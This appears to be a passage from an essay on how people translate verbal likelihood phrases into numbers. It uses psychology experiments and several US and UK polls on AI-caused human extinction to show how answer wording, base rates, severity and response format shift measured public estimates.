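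In a 2005 experiment, 29 students at the University of Maryland each listed seven phrases for expressing probability, ranked from lowest to highest. They used 102 different phrases, 64 of which appeared on only one list. Students who chose the same phrase often ranked it differently. "Good chance" ranged from fourth to sixth, and "almost certain" from third to sixth. At least one student ranked "fairly likely" third, below the middle of the scale.

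The students then used their phrases to describe 100 spinners and 100 possible future events, such as scientists finding a cure for AIDS within five years. Phrases with the same rank in two students' vocabularies had similar meanings, even when the words differed. One student's third phrase was "poor chance" and another's was "fairly likely", but the two probably used them for roughly the same probabilities. The difference in rank between two phrases was a better predictor of how similarly the students used them than a comparison of the phrases' membership functions.

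People may therefore divide the probability scale in much the same way and differ mainly in how they label the parts. However, the experiment's design favored this result. Each student placed exactly seven phrases along a scale marked 0%, 50% and 100%, and the instructions encouraged students to fill those three points first. That largely fixed the meanings of three of the seven ranks before the test began.

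If a phrase's meaning depends mostly on its rank among the phrases a person uses, one person's words can be translated into another's. For example, if a forecaster's second-highest phrase is "probable" and a decision maker's is "very likely", a translator would replace "probable" with "very likely". Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, tested several conversion methods in three studies. Participants judged the same events in numbers and in words, and the researchers compared how well different people's phrases matched before and after conversion. Conversion significantly reduced the errors in every case they studied.

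This kind of translation requires knowing both people's vocabularies, and it suits people who are trying to understand each other. In *Inter-personal Communication of Probabilities*, Budescu and Karelitz consider only a forecaster and a decision maker who both want to communicate as well as possible. Poll respondents may care much less about communicating well.

### When everyone gets the same four phrases

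A poll gives every respondent the same short list of answers, usually in order of likelihood. "Somewhat likely" is the second-highest of the four answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll for everyone, including people who would never use the phrase. This should reduce disagreement about what it means. Wallsten and Budescu cite a study of 19 phrases in which people differed less about the meanings when they saw the phrases in order than in a random list.

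A respondent who paid attention only to rank would divide the range from 0 to 100% into four steps, one for each answer. If the steps were equal, "not likely at all" would cover everything up to 25%, which is not what the words mean in ordinary English. Respondents who paid attention only to the words would use their own curves and disagree as much as Ruth and Omar do. Real respondents presumably pay attention to both. The experiments on personal vocabularies can't show how much weight respondents give to each, because the participants chose their own phrases.

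Adding "somewhat" to "likely" may lower the number a lot for one person and hardly at all for another, so there may be no single correct discount for it. Rapoport and colleagues tested the similar word "rather" and found that its effects followed no consistent pattern, whereas "very" generally strengthened a phrase. This is weak evidence, because they had only five participants for each modified phrase.

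The list of answers can also change a poll's results without changing what any of the words mean. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which adding phrases such as "very likely" and "almost certain" left people's curves for "likely" unchanged, but people picked "likely" as the best description less often because another phrase now fitted better. The share who choose an answer may therefore fall only because the pollster has added another option.

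### Words that point toward an event or away from it

Two phrases can stand for the same number but emphasize different outcomes. "There is a small chance that AI will destroy humanity" and "It is unlikely that AI will destroy humanity" could both describe a 10% chance, but the first draws attention to the possibility that it happens and the second to the possibility that it doesn't. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property of phrases *directionality*.

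Asking people for reasons reveals a phrase's direction, meaning whether it points toward the event happening or not happening. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, gives the example of a tennis match. If a player "has a chance" of winning, people explain that she is strong and skillful. If it is "uncertain" that she will win, they talk about her opponent's skill. Almost everyone agrees on the direction of most phrases, but some that combine a positive noun with a word for smallness are less clear. In "a small probability", for example, "probability" points toward the event, but "small" can prompt people to think of reasons against it.

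A phrase's direction, meaning whether it points toward something happening or not happening, can change decisions even when the implied probability is the same. Teigen and Brun asked people to advise a fictional patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended the treatment when they described it as having "some possibility" of helping, but only a third did when they described it as "quite uncertain" that it would help. People read both phrases as a probability of about 30% to 35%. In another group, which received only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment.

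A number seems to leave open whether to focus on the event happening or not happening, though it is not perfectly neutral. Teigen reports that when people complete a sentence such as "The team has a 30% chance of success, because...", they usually give reasons for success about as often as reasons against it, even though failure is more likely. For bad outcomes, most of the reasons people give are for the event happening, even at lower probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of extinction may therefore sound more alarmed than one who calls extinction "very unlikely", even if both have the same probability in mind.

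Researchers disagree about how separate direction is from probability. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, found a strong link between a phrase's direction and the shape of its curve, so the numbers already reflect part of the direction. Teigen replies that both positive and negative phrases exist for high, medium and low probabilities. He also cites research showing that people tend to call a 60% chance "probable" if it has risen from 30% and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%. The wording for the same probability therefore depends on what the speaker is comparing it with.

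A number may leave out part of what a person thinks. In three experiments, *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty* (1996) compared verbal answers such as "very likely" with numerical ones such as "80% chance". The verbal answers were more sensitive to changes meant to affect how uncertain people felt, and they predicted people's preferences better. A pollster who converts words into percentages could therefore lose information that helps predict how people will act.

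On most verbal scales, the answers for higher probabilities emphasize that the event could happen, and those for lower probabilities emphasize that it might not. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, the two lower answers are "not very likely" and "not likely at all". None of the poll's answers suits someone who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% and finds that frightening. "Not very likely" is closer to the number but sounds dismissive, while "somewhat likely" conveys the worry but probably overstates the chance. Some of the 34% who chose "somewhat likely" may have had this problem, and a scale that offered "a small but real chance" would show how many.

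## Does a word mean the same number when the event is rare and terrible?

Psychologists have collected many of their numbers for likelihood phrases without tying the phrases to an event. In *Verbal probabilities*, for example, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 809 people what "almost no chance" and six other phrases meant to them. When a phrase describes a specific event, people read it differently and disagree more. Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies, one of political forecasters and one of students, in which the numbers for most phrases varied more between people when the phrases had a specific context. The range of 60% to 85% that most of Kucharski's participants gave for "likely" is therefore probably too narrow for a question about AI.

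Human extinction has never happened, and it is about as bad as an outcome can be. Experiments have found that rarity and severity both change the number people take from a likelihood phrase, usually in opposite directions.

### Common and rare events

An event's *base rate* is how often events of its kind happen. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986), Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox tested whether it affects what people take a phrase to mean. In their first experiment, professional weather forecasters read statements about medical situations. According to Wallsten and Budescu, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% on average when it described a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, which is very common, and 18% when it described a flu shot having life-threatening effects. The forecasters should have been hard to sway, because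 the US National Weather Service allowed them to use "chance" only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain.

In the second experiment, students read similar forecasts about events that another group had already judged, some as more probable than others. For example, the students took "probable" to mean a higher number when the forecast was for snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than when it was for snow there in October.

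The students' answers looked like some kind of average of the phrase's usual meaning and the base rate:

number read = *w* × (number for the phrase alone) + (1 − *w*) × (base rate)

Here *w* is the weight the reader gives to the phrase. Suppose *w* is 0.7, a made-up value, and "likely" on its own means 75%. The reader would then take "likely" to mean 70.5% for an event that happens 60% of the time, and 52.5% for an event that practically never happens.

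The weight can't be the same for every phrase, though. Base rates strongly affected how people interpreted phrases from the middle of the scale upward, such as "possible", and had much less effect on low ones such as "rarely". If phrases about extinction followed this pattern, the usual number for "unlikely" would need little correction and the usual number for "likely" would need a lot.

It is also unclear what base rate people would use for extinction. Someone thinking about human history would use zero, while someone thinking about species in general would use a high rate, because most species that ever existed have died out.

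### Mild and terrible outcomes

Severity is harder to study because terrible events are usually rarer than mild ones. Weber and Hilton tried to separate severity from rarity in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). Their participants read a doctor's statements about various medical conditions and said what probability the doctor had in mind. Weber recounts in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994) that most people gave a higher number to a "slight chance" of an upset stomach than to a "slight chance" of skin cancer, which is much less common. But among people who thought they were equally at risk of both conditions, "slight chance" meant a higher number for skin cancer. This fits a *severity effect*, in which people read a phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is worse.

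Patt and Schrag describe the same research a little differently in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*. They say that once people learned the conditions were equally common, the numbers they gave rose with severity at first but fell for life-threatening conditions. Weber doesn't mention a fall. If there was one, the severity effect may not extend to death, let alone extinction.

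Other results are mixed too. Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients interpreted likelihood phrases about the side effects of blood transfusions in much the same way whether the side effect was illness or death. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) lists three papers that found a severity effect after controlling for base rates: Weber and Hilton's, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), and Harris and Corner (2011). Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rates explained.

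### Tact or the cost of being wrong?

Weber explains the severity effect by how much harm each kind of error would do. Readers of a vague phrase have to settle on a number, which could be too high or too low. A patient who underestimates a "slight chance" of skin cancer might skip checkups and die, while one who overestimates it has a few unnecessary checkups. Weber suggests that people start from the phrase's usual number and then imagine other values, and that fear makes them imagine more high values than low ones. If she is right, the effect should vanish when the two errors are equally harmful and reverse when overestimating is worse.

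In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert offer a different explanation. People often soften bad news with words like "possibly" even when they are fairly sure of it. The worse the news, the more readily a listener will suspect that the speaker is being tactful and that the true probability is therefore high.

In an experiment testing this, 810 people in France imagined their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and telling them the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, at around 4% a year. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or to break the news tactfully. The table shows the average of the probabilities that participants rated highest.

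| | Participants who heard uncertainty | Participants who heard tact | Everyone | Share who heard tact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% | 71% | 59% | 17% |
| Deafness | 55% | 74% | 67% | 60% |

The severity effect is the 8-point gap between 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. The two conditions have similar numbers within each of the first two columns, so the gap comes almost entirely from more people interpreting the news about deafness as tactful. If only 17% had done so, as with insomnia, the overall figure for deafness would have been about 58%.

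This result is hard to reconcile with Weber's account. Underestimating the risk of deafness is worse than underestimating that of insomnia, whatever the doctor's motive. Yet the 295 people who thought the doctor was simply expressing uncertainty in both cases gave nearly the same number for each, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

This finding is not conclusive, because participants explained the doctor's motive only after rating the probabilities. Someone who had given deafness a high number may have picked "tact" to justify it. The researchers also excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness, which made the analysis clearer but left out some who might have responded differently.

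Tact also can't explain everything. Weber cites research in which people read higher probabilities into phrases about better outcomes, and tact can't account for this because nobody needs to soften good news. Harris and Corner studied environmental risks, where a forecaster has less reason than a doctor to spare a particular listener's feelings. Most likely both explanations are partly right, and tact matters most when the news is personal.

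Which explanation is right matters for polls. A respondent to an AI poll isn't interpreting anyone's tact, so if tact fully explained the severity effect, the effect shouldn't appear in poll answers. The explanation based on the consequences of error could still apply to someone who feels that playing down extinction is worse than exaggerating it, although a wrong answer in a poll has no consequences for the respondent.

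### Reading a phrase and choosing one

In all the experiments above, people read a phrase someone else had chosen, whereas a poll respondent chooses one, so we can't assume the results apply to polls.

Patt and Schrag tested how people turn probabilities into words and words into probabilities. They gave each of 152 science students at Boston University one of four questionnaires. Half of the students played a television weather forecaster who believed an event had a 10% chance, and picked one of seven phrases to describe that chance. The event was either a devastating hurricane hitting the Boston area or snow flurries in September. The other half played viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and picked a range of probabilities for it.

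Forecasters most often chose "unlikely" for both events, but more of them used stronger phrases, such as "medium likelihood" or "likely", for the hurricane. Viewers gave the hurricane lower numbers, most often 1–10%, compared with 10–33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag conclude that forecasters exaggerate dangerous events and that audiences expect this and correct for it.

The French participants did the opposite with their doctor's words, but both groups may have been sensible. People may expect doctors to understate bad news and weather forecasters to overstate it. Or the viewers may have given the hurricane a lower number simply because they thought it was rarer, since nobody had told them that the two events were equally probable.

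Rarity can also affect which phrase people choose. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment from Windschitl and Weber's *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*. Participants learned that a traveler had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. They tended to choose phrases like "somewhat unlikely" when the destination was Calcutta and phrases like "quite unlikely" when it was Honolulu. Windschitl and Weber found that such effects can depend on how typical an event seems of its setting, even apart from how common people think it is.

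If people use weaker phrases for events that seem out of place, an analyst should convert those phrases to higher numbers. In the Honolulu case, "quite unlikely" meant 30%, well above the usual value for "unlikely". Readers did the reverse and gave phrases lower numbers when the event was rare. Applying the correction from the reading experiments to a poll could therefore make the conversion worse.

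| | Someone reading a phrase | Someone choosing a phrase for a given probability | Number to assign to the chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event seems rare or out of place | Usually infers a lower number | Chooses a weaker phrase | Higher than usual |
| The outcome is terrible | Often infers a higher number, but a lower one in the hurricane experiment | Chose a stronger phrase in the hurricane experiment | Lower than usual |

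When participants in the malaria study later tried to remember the probability, those who had read about Calcutta recalled higher numbers. They may never have fully accepted the 30%, in which case the destination changed what they believed as well as how they described it. In a poll, a frightening outcome could likewise make a respondent both think it more probable and choose a stronger word for it. Only the change in word choice calls for a different conversion from words to numbers.

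Tact can also affect which phrase a speaker chooses. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance of bad news, using one of seven phrases. In one scenario, the friend's newly bought used car might break down. Of those who said they had tried to be tactful, 51% chose a phrase that was too weak, compared with 14% of those who said they had just wanted to convey the probability. In a second scenario, where the friend's stocks might lose value, the figures were 26% and 6%.

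Poll respondents are more like the second group, who had no feelings to protect. That group was more likely to choose a phrase that was too strong (38% for the car and 31% for the stocks), which would fit the students' stronger words for the hurricane. But the experiment had no harmless event for comparison, and only one of the seven phrases, the rather unnatural "evenly probable", counted as correct.

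There is a weak case that people who call AI catastrophe "somewhat likely" have a lower number in mind than they would for an everyday event, because the outcome is so bad. There is also a weak case for a higher number, because extinction seems so far from ordinary experience. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger, because none of them asked about AI or human extinction, and the closest event they asked about was a hurricane.

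Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by telling one group that AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction this century and another that it has a 2% chance of causing some minor nuisance, then asking both to describe that chance using the answers pollsters offer. If the two groups chose different answers, that would show that the words people choose for the same probability depend on the event, at least among people who accepted the 2% figure.

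### Calling something "unlikely" when it almost never happens

In the tables of typical values, "unlikely" means about 20%, but people who use the word to make a prediction often mean something much rarer. Juanchich and Sirota, in *How much will the sea level rise?*, showed Americans a bar chart of projected sea level rise by 2100. The projections ranged from 10 to 18 inches, with the middle values the most common and only about 10% of projections at each end. Participants then completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the sea will rise ... inches."

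The chart included a rise that occurred in about 20% of the projections, which would have matched the usual meaning of "unlikely". Only 10% of participants chose a value from the middle of the chart. The other 90% chose an extreme, most often a rise larger than any projected. The values they chose occurred in 5.2% of the projections on average. When the sentence gave a probability of 10% to 33% instead of "unlikely", 85% chose a value from the middle.

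The participants then estimated the chance of the rise they had just called unlikely. Their average estimate was 24.6%, nearly five times the rise's frequency in the projections. In an earlier experiment that Juanchich and Sirota cite, people gave a 20% chance to an "unlikely" outcome that had never occurred in the data they saw.

Some of this gap may come from the wording. A person who writes 18 inches may mean "18 inches or more", which is at least as likely as exactly 18. That reading doesn't explain answers beyond the end of the chart, since no projection reached that far.

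Extinction is at the extreme end of what people imagine AI could do, like a sea-level rise beyond the end of the chart. Someone who calls it "unlikely" may mean that it is outside the range of outcomes they seriously expect, rather than that it has a one-in-five chance. Asking them for a number might not reveal this, because participants in the sea-level experiment gave numbers that fitted the word better than they fitted the evidence in front of them.

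### Where the scale runs out

Everyone whose estimate is low enough has to choose the lowest answer on a verbal scale. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, that answer was "not likely at all", which 14% chose. One of these respondents might put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 3% and another at one in a billion. The table compares several estimates that could all fall under this answer. The last column shows each probability multiplied by a world population of 8 billion.

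| Chance of extinction | Difference from 3%, in percentage points | How many times smaller than 3% | Average number of deaths this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 240 million |
| 1% | 2 | 3 | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 | 30 | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 2.9999 | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.9999999 | 30 million | 8 |

In percentage points, the last two rows are almost identical. For deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, they are 1,000 times apart.

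Whether the lost detail matters depends on what the analyst calculates. If all of the 14% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll meant 3%, their answers would add 0.42 percentage points to the public's mean estimate. If they all meant one in a billion, their answers would add almost nothing. Either way, the mean depends mostly on the people who said "somewhat likely" or "very likely".

The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, is much more sensitive to small numbers. Changing the same 14% of estimates from 3% to one in a billion would make it about 11 times smaller. Differences between very small probabilities also matter more for a group of skeptics. If everyone on a panel answers "not likely at all", their mean could be 3% or one in a billion, and we couldn't tell which from their verbal answers.

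More precise verbal scales also fail to separate very small probabilities. According to Teigen, the lowest step covers 0–1% on the scales of the European Food Safety Authority and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and everything under 10% on NATO's. Even the 0–1% step includes estimates that differ by a factor of ten million or more.

Research on what likelihood phrases mean offers little help with numbers this small. The lowest value Bonnefon and Villejoubert offered their participants was 10%, more than twice the actual rate of either condition. Surveys that ask the same people for both a word and a number can show roughly where the lowest verbal answer begins, but only if respondents can give very small numbers.

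Many respondents may not have a specific probability in mind. Patt and Schrag cite research showing that people tend to regard a very unlikely event as impossible when their concern is below some threshold, and to take precautions when it is above that threshold, whether or not the probability justifies them. For these people, "not likely at all" may mean only that they have decided not to worry about the event. If a pollster pressed them to choose between one in a thousand and one in a million, most of their answers would be guesses.

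## What happens when the question is asked in words and then in numbers?

The clearest way to learn what "not at all likely" means to poll respondents would be to ask the same people about the same event twice, once in words and once as a percentage. Nobody seems to have published such a survey about human extinction from AI. The closest match is a pair of US polls from spring 2023 by the think tank Rethink Priorities. The first asked for answers in words, and the second, seven weeks later, asked a new sample for percentages. The second sample looks far more worried, but the polls also asked about different time periods, which could explain much of the gap.

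### Two polls by Rethink Priorities

Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,444 US adults on April 14, 2023, about how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* reports that 9% thought it at least "moderately likely" within 10 years and 22% within 50. The most popular answer was "not at all likely". People who didn't want to dismiss the risk completely could choose "only slightly likely".

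A few days earlier, 44% of YouGov's respondents had called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, double the 22% in Rethink Priorities' 50-year question. YouGov set no time limit, which may explain part of the gap, but the answer options probably mattered too. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could choose "only slightly likely" in Rethink Priorities' poll, but might settle for "somewhat likely" in YouGov's, which lacked that option.

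In the second poll, on June 2 and 3, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of respondents answered exactly zero.

Hardly anyone in the upper half of this group can have been close to indifferent. For the overall mean to reach 26%, the upper half must have averaged between about 41% and 52%. Their average would be at the top of that range if everyone in the lower half answered zero, and at the bottom if everyone there who didn't answer zero answered 15%.

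These figures are estimates for the US adult population, not raw counts. Both polls recruited paid volunteers from the website Prolific. The researchers modeled how answers varied with age, education, party and other characteristics, then weighted the model's predictions by the number of Americans of each type. This corrects for a sample with too many young people, for example, but not for differences between Prolific users and other Americans who share those characteristics.

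### Which period does the 66% refer to?

In the June report, Rethink Priorities says that 66% of the population had called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in April. The report does not specify whether this figure is for the 10-year question or the 50-year one, so comparing it with the new median of 15% doesn't establish that people sound much more worried in numbers than in words.

The 66% figure is probably for 10 years. If 66% said "not at all likely" and 9% said "moderately likely" or more, that leaves 25% for "only slightly likely", which is plausible. For 50 years it would leave only 12%, fewer than the 22% who said "moderately likely" or more. That is possible, but Elsey and Moss's description of the results makes it less likely. They say a majority chose either "not at all likely" or "only slightly likely", and that "not at all likely" was the most popular single answer. If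 two thirds had chosen "not at all likely" even for 50 years, that answer would presumably have had a clear majority for both periods, and they would probably have said so.

The period makes a big difference. Suppose a person thinks the chance of extinction is the same in every year until 2100, which was 77 years away. If their chance by 2100 is *p*, their chance within *t* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/77)

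| Chance by 2100 | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.65% | 0.13% |
| 15% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 36% | 9% |
| 90% | 78% | 26% |

The median answer of 15% by 2100 therefore corresponds to about 2% within 10 years. In Kucharski's quiz, 2% was also the median value for "almost no chance". If the 66% refers to 10 years, a typical American could have said "not at all likely" in April and 15% in June without changing their mind.

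If the 66% refers to 50 years, the two polls are harder to reconcile. Half of the June sample gave answers that correspond to at least a 10% chance within 50 years. For 66% to call that outcome "not at all likely", at least 16% of the population would have to use the phrase for a chance of 10% or more, which is possible but would be surprising.

The constant yearly chance is an assumption made for convenience. Someone who expects a dangerous AI system around 2030 would put much more of the risk in the first 10 years than this assumption does, and someone who expects it in 2080 would put almost none there. We also don't know whether respondents adjust their numbers to the period in even roughly this way.

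The seven weeks between the polls probably explain little of the difference between their results. Both polls asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. The share answering "not at all" fell from 27% in April to 24% in June, and the share answering "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities calculates that a randomly chosen adult in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen adult in April, where 50% would mean no difference.

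The content of the June poll is a more serious complication. Respondents said whether they agreed with a public statement by prominent AI researchers and executives that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Anyone who read the statement before giving a percentage had just learned that well-known people in the industry took extinction seriously.

So the pair doesn't show that percentages make people sound more worried than words do. It also can't give a number for "moderately likely". An analyst could match the 22% who chose "moderately likely" or higher for 50 years with the 22% who gave the highest percentages in June. But this would treat two samples as one and assume a constant yearly chance to convert between the periods, so the result would be a guess, though perhaps not a very bad one.

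### One sample asked both ways, about different events

Public First, which later ran the Politico poll, came closer to the ideal test in March 2023. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports that 28% of its 2,052 US respondents thought there was a real risk of AI causing a breakdown in human civilization within 50 years. The survey also asked respondents to estimate the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction within 100 years, and around half of the sample put it below 1 in 100.

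The report then says that "just over a quarter (19%)" gave a probability of at least 10%, so either the words or the number is wrong. If 19% is right, at least 9% of the sample saw a real risk of breakdown but put the chance of extinction below 10%. Those answers are consistent, because billions of people could survive a breakdown of civilization.

In the UK version of the poll, with 2,000 adults, Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) found that 20% saw a real risk of breakdown and 21% gave extinction a probability of at least 10%. As before, around half put it below 1 in 100. The published totals can't show whether the two groups of about a fifth were the same people, so we can't tell whether "a real risk" goes with a double-digit chance of extinction.

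Both versions also used words to ask about a breakdown and numbers to ask about extinction, over periods of different lengths, so the answers don't show what number a respondent would attach to "a real risk" of either one.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a later survey of people attending a talk at Harvard, combined the two formats by pairing each phrase with a range of percentages. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but because it defines each phrase for respondents, it can't show what they would have meant by the phrase on their own.

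### Percentages depend on how the pollster asks for them

Answers in numbers are unstable too, so the percentages aren't a reliable standard for judging the verbal answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024) lists a median answer of 1% to Public First's extinction question. Less than three months later, Rethink Priorities' median was 15%. Both polls asked US adults about extinction from AI within roughly a century.

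The most obvious difference is that Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest. A respondent who sees two options below 1% learns that very small numbers are normal answers, and may take the middle of the list as a sign of what most people think. Someone asked to give a percentage without a list gets neither hint, and may feel that 15% is low on a scale that runs to 100%.

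Answers to Public First's follow-up question suggest that some people weren't judging AI by itself. Among those who answered below 1%, the most common reason, chosen by 53%, was that other things such as climate change or nuclear war were more likely to destroy civilization. That is a reason to rank AI below those threats, but it gives little basis for choosing between a 0.1% and a 5% chance from AI.

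The same problem affects questions about extinction in general. *Public opinion about existential risk*, by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes a July 2018 survey of 395 Americans, who completed a sentence by typing a percentage. The median for human extinction from any cause was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. Rethink Priorities' sample later gave 15% for extinction from AI alone by 2100, three times the 5% for any cause within 100 years. AI had become much more prominent in the meantime, but it's hard to believe that this more than tripled the public's estimate of the total risk.

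People could type any decimal in the 2018 survey, but few did. For the 50-year question, 34% answered zero, 19% answered 1%, and only 5% gave an answer in between. Some of the people who answered zero presumably meant "impossible", and others "less than half a percent".

Respondents also rated how sure they were of their 50-year estimate on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 80, and the most common answer was 100. Yet 49 people volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Many respondents seem to have come up with a number on the spot and then felt sure of it.

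Earlier surveys that the 2018 study reviews show how far the median can move. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg offered people 18 options for the chance of extinction within 50 years, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people, with identical wording, had medians of 1% and 0.00001%, which is one in 10 million. A few answers can move the median this far when a group is split almost evenly between tiny numbers and 1% or more. The means in Greenberg's studies were far steadier, between 11% and 18%, because they depend mostly on the people who give large numbers. (Some of those people may choose 50% to mean "I have no idea".)

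*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey in which people rated the chance that AI leads to human extinction "in the next decade or two" on a slider from 0 to 100%, in steps of one point. Someone who believed the chance was one in 1,000 had to choose between 0% and 1%. Because the slider started at zero, a respondent who left it alone can't be distinguished from one who thought extinction was impossible.

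### From 2% to one in 30 million

The largest format effect comes from a survey connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, and in it superforecasters and experts predicted threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

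The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for percentages, their median estimates were close to those of the experts:

| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | College graduates | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 0.38% | 3% |

In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

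The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. The odds format alone may make people think of rare events, since they mostly see odds in connection with lotteries and accidents. The examples may also have influenced the answers, because both medians are just beyond the example about the newborn president. Someone who feels that extinction is "rarer than any of these" and picks a somewhat larger X would produce this result without having any view about whether the chance is one in 30 million or one in 30,000.

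A further experiment could separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the odds format. One group would see the same rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and answer in percentages. Another would see only everyday examples, such as a die landing on five, and answer in odds. If the first group gave tiny probabilities and the second didn't, the examples would be the cause.

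Either way, the result undermines a simple comparison between the public and forecasters. When the graduates answered in percentages, they thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as the superforecasters did. When they answered in odds, their estimate was over 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%. A journalist could report that the public is more worried than the best forecasters, or less worried, depending on which answer they used.

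The graduates' view of how AI compares with other dangers changed much less. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. People may be fairly consistent about which risks are larger while having only a vague idea of how large any of them is.

Nobody gave the tournament's experts and superforecasters the odds version. Their answers would presumably have changed less, since many had already thought about the question and were used to working with small probabilities. But expertise doesn't eliminate format effects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked AI researchers about future developments in two formats. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others asked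 for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both formats should give the same probability curve, but the researchers' answers differed between them on every prediction question. The survey team averaged the two.

### Do words or numbers predict what people will do?

We can't use extinction forecasts to learn which format works better, because nobody would be left to check them, but we can check forecasts of purchases. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), the economist Thomas Juster compared the usual question of whether a household intended to buy something, such as a car, with a question about the probability that it would. His probability scale had 11 steps, from practically no chance to practically certain, each labeled with a phrase and odds. The probabilities predicted purchases better than the intentions did.

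Much of the advantage came from people who said they had no intention of buying. They made a large share of the purchases because there were so many of them and their chance of buying was low but not zero. The intentions question put a household with no chance of buying a car in the same group as one with a 20% chance. A verbal poll can similarly group very different estimates under "not at all likely".

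Juster's scale used both words and numbers, so his result does not clearly show that numbers work better. The scale also had more steps than the question it replaced, and some of the improvement may have come from that. He was also asking people about their own plans, which they know far more about than the future of AI. The same kind of scale is an odd fit for extinction. One of the surveys that the 2018 study reviews, by Randle and Eckersley, used labels like Juster's, describing a 1% chance as "no chance, almost no chance" and a 20% chance as a "slight possibility". The first label suits a 1% chance of buying a car this year better than a 1% chance of human extinction this century, yet 1% was the lowest answer available. The survey covered 2,073 people in four countries, and 24% of them put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more.

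The psychologists Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells argue for asking about likelihood in words. In the three experiments in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, verbal answers predicted preferences better than numerical ones did. They suggest that asking for a number makes people reason deliberately and apply rules. Many real choices depend on a more intuitive sense of likelihood, which a phrase may capture better. If so, a respondent who calls AI catastrophe "somewhat likely" but then writes 2% may vote according to the phrase.

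One reply is that a good predictor of choices needn't be a good measure of probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that likelihood phrases convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. A phrase that implies a recommendation is likely to predict what people prefer. That makes it more useful to a campaign manager but less useful to someone who wants to compare the public's estimate with an expert's 5%.

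Numbers also communicate probabilities better than words do. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 participants that tested how well people's readings matched an official scheme defining likelihood phrases by numerical ranges. People did better with numbers, or with words and numbers together, than with words alone, and they distinguished low probabilities from high ones more clearly. However, both experiments tested how people interpret someone else's forecast, so they answer Windschitl and Wells only indirectly. A respondent who invents a percentage on the spot will communicate it precisely but may not believe it.

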